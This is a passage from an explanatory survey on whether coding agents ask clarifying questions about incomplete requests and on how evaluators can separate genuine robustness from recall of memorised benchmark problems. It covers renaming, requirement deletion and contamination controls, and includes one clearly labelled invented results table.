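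| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds under the strong instruction than under the neutral one. Llama mostly asked more often, whether or not anything was missing, and DeepSeek asked less often as the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it fixed about as many fully described bugs as Claude Sonnet 4.

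When most requests are complete, a large share of a model's questions can be needless. Suppose 10 requests in 100 have a gap worth asking about. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate instruction would ask questions on about 9 of those 10 requests, but also on about 22 of the 90 complete ones, so roughly 70% of its interruptions would be needless. For Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong instruction, the figure would be about 25%.

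Models would probably miss more gaps in ordinary requests, where only a single rule may be missing, than in these much vaguer summaries. However, some of the questions counted as needless may have been justified, since OpenAI's audit found hidden requirements even in the full versions of some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

### Good and bad questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compared what the agents asked when the prompt required them to ask. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds, and got little information. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find. One summary left out the name of a method that failed on a certain kind of input. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method it was, and the simulated user named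 it.

Searching before asking saves the user's time. Claude Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0, but they gained a similar amount of information. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway.

But searching the code takes computing time. When Claude Sonnet 4 had only the summary and no one to ask, it explored so much code and tried so many fixes that the researchers ran only 100 of the 500 tasks in that setting to save money. Searching also can't entirely replace asking the user, because the code shows what a program does now, which may be what the user wants to change.

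### How much the answers restore

When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. Because these are shares of the full-report success rate, a model that solved 50% of the tasks with full reports and 30% with summaries would already be at 60% before asking anything. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which many real users wouldn't.

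A benchmark from October 2026 gives a clearer picture of the loss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client before it starts coding. Its program must then pass every test. For two of the nine models, the researchers compared this with no client contact and with complete requirements from the start:

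| Model | No contact | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. The instructions told every agent to clarify important details, so these results show how well the models ask when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted. Some of the missing details covered how to run the program and format its output. Even a sensible program would fail the tests without them, which partly explains the very low scores when agents couldn't ask.

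Some of the remaining loss comes from misunderstanding. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 2.8–6.4% of the initially missing requirements that the client had fully explained. Even this small share matters because one failed test fails the whole task. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding each requirement, it would have a 23% chance of misunderstanding at least one in a task with five.

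### Getting models to ask better questions

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the simplest remedy, but its effect varied widely between models in *Ambig-SWE*. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more elaborate prompt, which tells the agent to rate how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and to ask for clarification when the rating reaches a set threshold. A developer could lower the threshold where mistakes matter more. But the method depends on accurate ratings, and a model that doesn't notice a gap will rate the request as complete.

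Edwards and Schuster used a separate agent to detect gaps. On vague versions of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, their system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The method did less well on the short tasks in the *CONTRA* experiments. It raised the share of gaps that GPT-5.5 asked about from 15% to 20%, but the share of the model's questions that addressed a new gap fell from 59% to 34%.

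ClarifyGPT asks only when its sample programs disagree, so it misses a gap that the model always fills in the same way. CONTRA avoids this by starting from possible questions. The model lists questions with two plausible answers each and discards any that are irrelevant or that the description already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups reliably give different outputs. For the task about the maximum of a mixed list, this would force the model to write the whole-number version that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never produced by itself, but only if the model first came up with the question.

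With this method, GPT-5.5 asked about 37% of the gaps, more than twice as many as before, and half of its questions addressed a new gap. But its pass@1 rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.1% to 57.3%. The percentages fit a sample of 328 tasks, so the gains would be seven programs and four, which could be due to chance. The gaps in these tasks can matter, because the models in the earlier *ClarifyCodeBench* tests did much worse after the deletions and regained most of the loss when they received all the recorded answers. Perhaps GPT-5.5 would have guessed many of the additional details correctly without asking. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every question that reaches the last check requires six programs.

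Training could make asking a habit that doesn't depend on the prompt, but it requires suitable examples and access to the model's weights. ClarifyCoder fine-tunes coding models on artificial examples of unclear tasks. According to Richter and Papadakis, it generates those examples with ClarifyGPT's strategy, so the training data may include few gaps that all the sample programs fill in the same way. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the questions themselves, which removes the bias towards guessing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this for agents that use tools such as booking systems, rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. The reward also has to account for the burden on the user, or the model could learn to ask too many questions.

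Listing assumptions after the work is done avoids interrupting the user, but agents seldom do it well by default. Fang and colleagues had Claude Code, this time with Claude Opus 5, make 40 small changes to real projects and briefly explain each one. It mentioned 70 decisions in its explanations, but said what the request had left open for only 4.3% of them and gave an alternative for 7.1%. A plugin based on CONTRA raised these figures to 59.7% and 47.8%. Half of the requests were complete, so not every decision involved a gap.

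In a demonstration, a developer asked an agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The agent's change also enabled other formats, which it didn't explain in its summary. The plugin reported this as a decision for the developer to check. The coding took 40 seconds and cost $0.47. The report took another 90 seconds, and the plugin added $0.23, which included testing the alternative. The developer also had to read five entries about a one-line request.

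## How can genuine robustness be told apart from reliance on cues?

A pass rate after deletion can't distinguish genuine robustness from reliance on cues, because a model may write the same program whether it worked out the task or recognised the function name. An evaluator has to edit the prompt in several ways and check that the model's answer changes when it should and stays the same otherwise. No published experiment on code seems to combine all the necessary controls. The closest is SchrodingerRepo, a 2026 framework that disguises a codebase without changing what it does.

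### Three kinds of edit

Ismailov and Asanova want models to stay steady when an edit is harmless and to adapt or refuse when it changes the task. Heavy deletion calls for a further response, because the remaining prompt may fit the old program and several others. Let I(d) again be the set of programs that fit a description d, and P* the program that the user originally wanted. An edit that turns d into d′ can have these effects:

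| Effect of the edit | In symbols | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The task stays the same | I(d′) = I(d) | Write a program that behaves as before |
| The old program becomes wrong | P* is not in I(d′) | Write a different program |
| The old program still fits, but so do others that the user would not want | P* is in I(d′), and I(d′) has grown | Ask, or state the assumption |

A lookup table could store one solution for each function name and ignore the description. It would still pass every test if the description contained a typing error or was partly or wholly deleted, so it would look perfectly robust. But it would also return the largest number when the description of findMax specified the smallest, and it would never ask for clarification. A model that asked for clarification on every prompt would have the opposite fault, since it would interrupt users whose requests were complete.

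A protocol that tests all three responses needs seven steps:

| Step | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Give the model only the signature | The signature alone accounts for the passes |
| 2. Replace the function name and other names | The model recognised a name |
| 3. Delete whole requirements instead of random words | Only filler words were missing |
| 4. Have people judge whether the remaining prompt still determines the task | The deleted requirement was redundant |
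| 5. Change the task and write new tests for it | The model returns the usual solution whatever the prompt asks for |
| 6. Repeat the steps on problems newer than the model | The model remembered the problem |
| 7. Let the model ask questions | The instruction to write code forced it to guess |

Every step also needs the unedited prompt as a baseline, and several runs per prompt because a borderline task can pass once and fail the next time.

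### The signature alone

Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools*, ran the first control on HumanEval. They removed the description and examples from all 164 problems, leaving the function's name and parameters. In a separate test, they kept the description and replaced the name with "foo". The share of problems solved was:

| Tool (early 2023) | Full prompt | Signature only | Description kept, name replaced |
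|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.2% | 22.0% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.3% | 20.1% | 42.1% |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 31.1% | 14.6% | 27.4% |

Without any description, the tools still solved between a third and a half as many problems as before. Replacing the name lowered scores by only about 4 points when the description was there to compensate. These tools are out of date, but the control is easy to repeat on a current model.

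The signature-only score also shows how much a deletion could have destroyed. Let F be the pass rate with the full prompt, S the rate with the signature only, and D the rate after deletion. The description adds F − S points, and the share of them that survives is

(D − S) / (F − S)

Suppose F is 90% and D is 85%. If S is 35%, the description added 55 points and 50 of those points (91%) remained after the deletion, so the model made good use of the few words left. If S is 80%, the description added only 10 points and the deletion removed half of them, although the pass rate after deletion is the same. Ismailov and Asanova don't report S, so their 85% could fit either case.

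A high S suggests a fault but does not prove one. Researchers have long used a similar control for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one model on only the second sentence of each pair. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model given both sentences, so the two-sentence model could often have ignored the first sentence. To find out whether it did, they edited the first sentence of 300 pairs so that a different answer became correct. The two-sentence model got about 73% of the edited pairs right, which showed that it had learned to use both sentences even though one was often enough.

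A low S doesn't rule out reliance on cues either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that some exploitable patterns appear only in the full input. In a coding task, such a cue could be a name like "Dr. John Wesley", which apparently led Codex to a whole HackerRank problem. The name was in the description, so a signature-only test would miss it.

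A stripped prompt is also an unusual input for a model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that when a model gives the same answer to a partial input, it may have ignored the missing part even when it was present, or may just be reacting to an input unlike those it was trained on. The protocol therefore needs edits that keep the prompt complete and ordinary-looking but change the right answer.

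### More than one replacement name

Masking the function name in the deletion experiment couldn't show whether the name had described the task or triggered recall of it. Comparing pass rates under three names would help separate these effects. For LeetCode 434, the names could be the original countSegments, an equally informative name that no published problem uses, such as tallyTextChunks, and the neutral "solved". If the pass rates were 85%, 81% and 65%, about 4 points of the 20-point drop would depend on the familiar wording and 16 on the meaning. The 4 points would be a minimum, because a synonym can also trigger recall of the published problem.

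Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found more direct evidence that names can trigger recall. They gave models existing programs with new inputs and asked for the output. Sometimes a model returned the original dataset's listed output for the old input. GPT-4o did so for 13 LiveCodeBench samples with the original names, but for only 5 with names made of look-alike characters and 2 with misleading names. The figures for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never did it on LiveCodeBench, so the effect depends on the model.

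The choice of replacement names can change the result. On 96 complex LiveCodeBench programs, GPT-4o predicted the right output 82.9% of the time with the original names, 75.5% with placeholders such as "var1", 68.7% with look-alike strings and 82.3% with misleading names. Look-alike strings probably do extra harm because they make variables easy to confuse. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an older study in which misleading names did more harm than random strings. An evaluator who tries only one kind of replacement may therefore measure an effect specific to that kind.

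The results also depend on the task. According to *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), replacing names with random ones reduced the share of algorithms that models recognised in source code by only 4 to 5 percentage points. Those models could read the whole program, while a model given a stripped prompt has little information besides the name.

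### Requirements instead of words

Random deletion tends to leave the subject of a task in place, and it can remove very different information from two prompts that lose the same number of words. Akli and colleagues controlled what was missing by limiting their one-requirement deletions to a fixed list: bounds, ordering rules, conditions on the input, edge cases, formal constraints, error handling, and the type or format of the output. They revised the instructions for the edits until the judging model rated at least 85% as following the rules. Three researchers then checked 100 edits of all kinds and agreed with the model on 97% of them.

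These checks show that an edit removed a requirement, but the rest of the prompt may still imply it. In one LiveCodeBench task, a worked example still implied both properties after the words "distinct positive" were removed. Someone has to read the remaining prompt and decide whether it still determines the task.

The most practical test is to give the shortened prompt to several programmers who don't know the original and ask for the expected output on a few well-chosen inputs. Given only the signature of LeetCode 434 and the input "Hello, my name is John", one programmer might answer 5 by counting words, and another 2 by splitting at the comma. The prompt is then ambiguous, and a good model should say so. If everyone answers 5, it is reasonable for the model to write the code without asking a question. Asking people whether the prompt is clear would be less reliable, because someone who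 has settled on one reading may not notice another. Checking whether a model's own programs agree can't replace the test either, because they often share the same wrong reading.

The step that tests whether the model asks questions can use the same shortened prompts. The evaluator runs each prompt twice, once requiring code and once allowing either code or a question. The first run measures how well the model guesses the missing details, and the second shows whether it guesses when it could ask. The test also needs complete prompts, to detect models that ask questions even when nothing is missing.

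### New tasks with new tests

Testing whether a model adapts requires expected outputs for the altered task, and writing these by hand is slow. To avoid this, Karmakar and colleagues (2022) wrote problem descriptions with blanks that can take different values, and a reference program supplies the right output for each version. One description asks for a function that doubles every character of one kind in a string and triples every character of another, where the kinds could be letters, numbers or question marks. A problem can have up to 250 variants, and averaging a model's results over all variants that share a value shows which values it handles poorly.

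They tried this on Codex with more than ten problems. In one, the blank named the method for turning a string into a hash, a fixed-length code, and Codex solved 67% of the variants. In a version of the Fizz Buzz exercise, which tests numbers for divisibility, Codex sometimes read "twenty-three" as 23 and sometimes as a subtraction. Such misreadings don't come from returning a stored solution, so the evaluator should also run failing programs on the original problem's tests to see which ones solve that problem instead.

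The 250 variants generated from a problem's template share one structure, so they provide much less evidence than 250 separate problems would. A mistake in the reference program would also affect every variant.

### Problems the model can't have seen

Testing on new problems rules out memory of the problem itself, but comparing how much deletion lowers the pass rate on old and new problems requires a large sample. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 85% and 75% requires about 250 problems in each group, and the deletion experiment used only 50 in total.

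The choice of new problems also determines which kind of memory the comparison can detect. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked models which file contained a bug, given only the bug report and the project's name. They used reports from SWE-bench Verified, 217 mostly newer reports from the same projects, and 245 reports from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. Lower accuracy on the newer reports from the same projects would suggest that models remember particular bugs, while lower accuracy only on the other projects would suggest that they know the benchmark's projects unusually well.

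The models did much better on SWE-bench Verified than on projects outside it, but even their best score on outside projects, 53%, is high for a model that can't see any code. Some bug reports mention a file path, so the researchers also calculated scores without those reports. Much of the accuracy that file paths don't explain probably comes from general knowledge of well-known software.

If there aren't enough new problems, an evaluator can try to remove the old ones that a model has probably seen. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. It first tests whether a project was in the training data by checking whether the model can finish code snippets that recur in that project but are rare elsewhere. It then checks whether the fix for each bug was still in the project shortly before the model's training data ended. On three open models with known training data,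 the method scored about 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

On medium-difficulty bugs, removing the flagged tasks lowered the success rates of most leading systems by more than 20% in relative terms. The loss shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalise better. That is plausible, but removing tasks also changes the mix of bugs. Developers later rewrote or removed the fixes for many of the remaining bugs, and such code may be harder to repair for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

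### SchrodingerRepo: the same bug in a disguised codebase

Chen and colleagues combined two of these controls, new names and new tasks, in SchrodingerRepo. They first looked for signs that models remembered SWE-bench Verified. Experts split each bug report into pieces and revealed them round by round, from general to specific, to a model that had no access to the code. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced details of the task it had not yet seen. These checks produced the recall rate of more than 65% mentioned earlier.

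The framework then disguises each task in four ways:

1. **Rewording.** A language model rewrites the bug report, and another checks that nothing important is missing.
2. **Renaming.** The project's files, modules, classes and functions get new names, which stay consistent throughout. The names of Python's own functions and of outside libraries don't change. A translator converts the agent's commands back, so the original code still runs.
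3. **Reordering.** Functions and classes appear in a different order within their files.
4. **Rewriting.** The code around the bug takes a different form but behaves the same way.

The last two apply only to the files or code that the known fix touches. The researchers kept a reordered or rewritten version only if it still had the bug and still passed the tests that the original code passed. They ran each task under three different disguises and averaged the results. The pass@1 scores were:

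| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded report | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Renamed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Rewording the report made almost no difference, while renaming lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. All four changes together lowered these models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its drop isn't directly comparable.

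The agents also took more actions on the disguised tasks. DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 100 instead of 46, and more than 80% of the additional actions went into finding and reading code. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same fix. At least in that case, familiar names had helped the agent find the right file, but it could work out the repair without them.

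### What the newer tasks can show

The disguise might make every task harder. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) in both the original and the fully disguised version. They conclude that the disguise doesn't make the tasks themselves harder.

That result is weaker than it looks, because renaming can't lower the model's score on the 91 tasks it fails anyway. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes under the disguise. The same relative loss here would be only four or five tasks. If, in one run of each version, five tasks went from solved to unsolved and five went the other way, the 95% confidence interval for the net change would be about six tasks in either direction. A relative loss as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified could therefore have gone undetected.

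The number of actions an agent takes is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on whether a task passes. The disguise raised this number for GPT-5.4-mini by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. This suggests that unfamiliar names matter more when the model knew the old ones. But the two sets also contain different projects, and the agent might explore some projects more thoroughly than others regardless of the names.

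Renaming can remove meaning as well as familiarity. Some new names keep most of the original meaning, as when the Django path "db/models/fields" becomes "storage_engine/object_models/entries". Others lose most of it, as when QuerySet, a class that represents the database records matching a query, becomes LedgerSuite. Even a developer who had never seen Django would find LedgerSuite less helpful than QuerySet. A version that used only close synonyms would show how much of the performance loss comes from missing meaning.

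SchrodingerRepo also keeps every requirement in the bug report. It tests how much agents rely on a familiar codebase, not how they respond when the user leaves something out.

### Three models with the same score

The invented results below show how the full protocol could distinguish models that look identical after deletion. The prompt requires code and the figures are pass rates in all but the last two rows.

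| Control | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old problems, full prompt | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Old problems, requirements deleted | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Old problems, signature only | 35% | 80% | 50% |
| Old problems, requirements deleted and name replaced | 80% | 45% | 76% |
| New problems, full prompt | 86% | 84% | 86% |
| New problems, requirements deleted | 80% | 42% | 80% |
| Changed tasks, new tests | 84% | 30% | 82% |
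| Open prompts on which it asks or states an assumption | 75% | 4% | 5% |
| Complete prompts on which it asks needlessly | 5% | 1% | 1% |

Model B relies on recall. Its score on old problems barely drops without the description but falls by 40 points when the name changes. It solves 84% of new problems from full prompts, so it can program, but deleting requirements halves that score. It also fails most changed tasks. If the failing programs pass the tests for the original tasks, the model is returning the old solutions.

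Model C infers the usual task from general knowledge. It handles new names and new problems, and it adapts when the task changes. But it almost never points out that a prompt is missing details, so a user with an unusual requirement would get the wrong program without a warning. Training it on newer problems wouldn't help much, but training it to ask clarifying questions might.

Model A guesses as well as Model C when it has to. When it is allowed to ask questions, it flags three-quarters of the open prompts and rarely asks unnecessarily. It is the only one of the three models that does well on all three kinds of edit.

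Real models are unlikely to be this distinct. The same model might recall famous problems, infer the requirements of ordinary ones and ask only when a prompt is nearly empty. Averages would hide this, so an evaluator should also report results separately for well-known and obscure problems.

### Names, knowledge and recall

Even the full protocol can't show that a model is wrong to rely on a name, because programmers choose descriptive names to tell other people what the code is for. When Le and colleagues showed GPT-4o a program for the game Minesweeper, it recognised the game. After they replaced the names, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. Across a set of such programs, its score for summarising their purpose fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Human readers would probably have done worse without the names too, but the experiment didn't include any. A drop after masking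 shows that the model used the name, but without a human comparison it can't show whether the model relied on it too much.

Recall and knowledge are also hard to separate, because a model learns what programmers usually do from the same solutions it might memorise. A model that has seen thousands of programs for counting words may remember none of them exactly and still write nearly the same code. Testing on new problems doesn't fully solve this, since many are variations on old ones. An evaluator could instead rank new problems by how closely they resemble published ones and measure how quickly the model's tolerance of missing detail declines as the resemblance decreases. A sharp drop once problems are no longer near-copies would suggest recall, while a gradual decline would suggest that there is no clear boundary between recall and knowledge.
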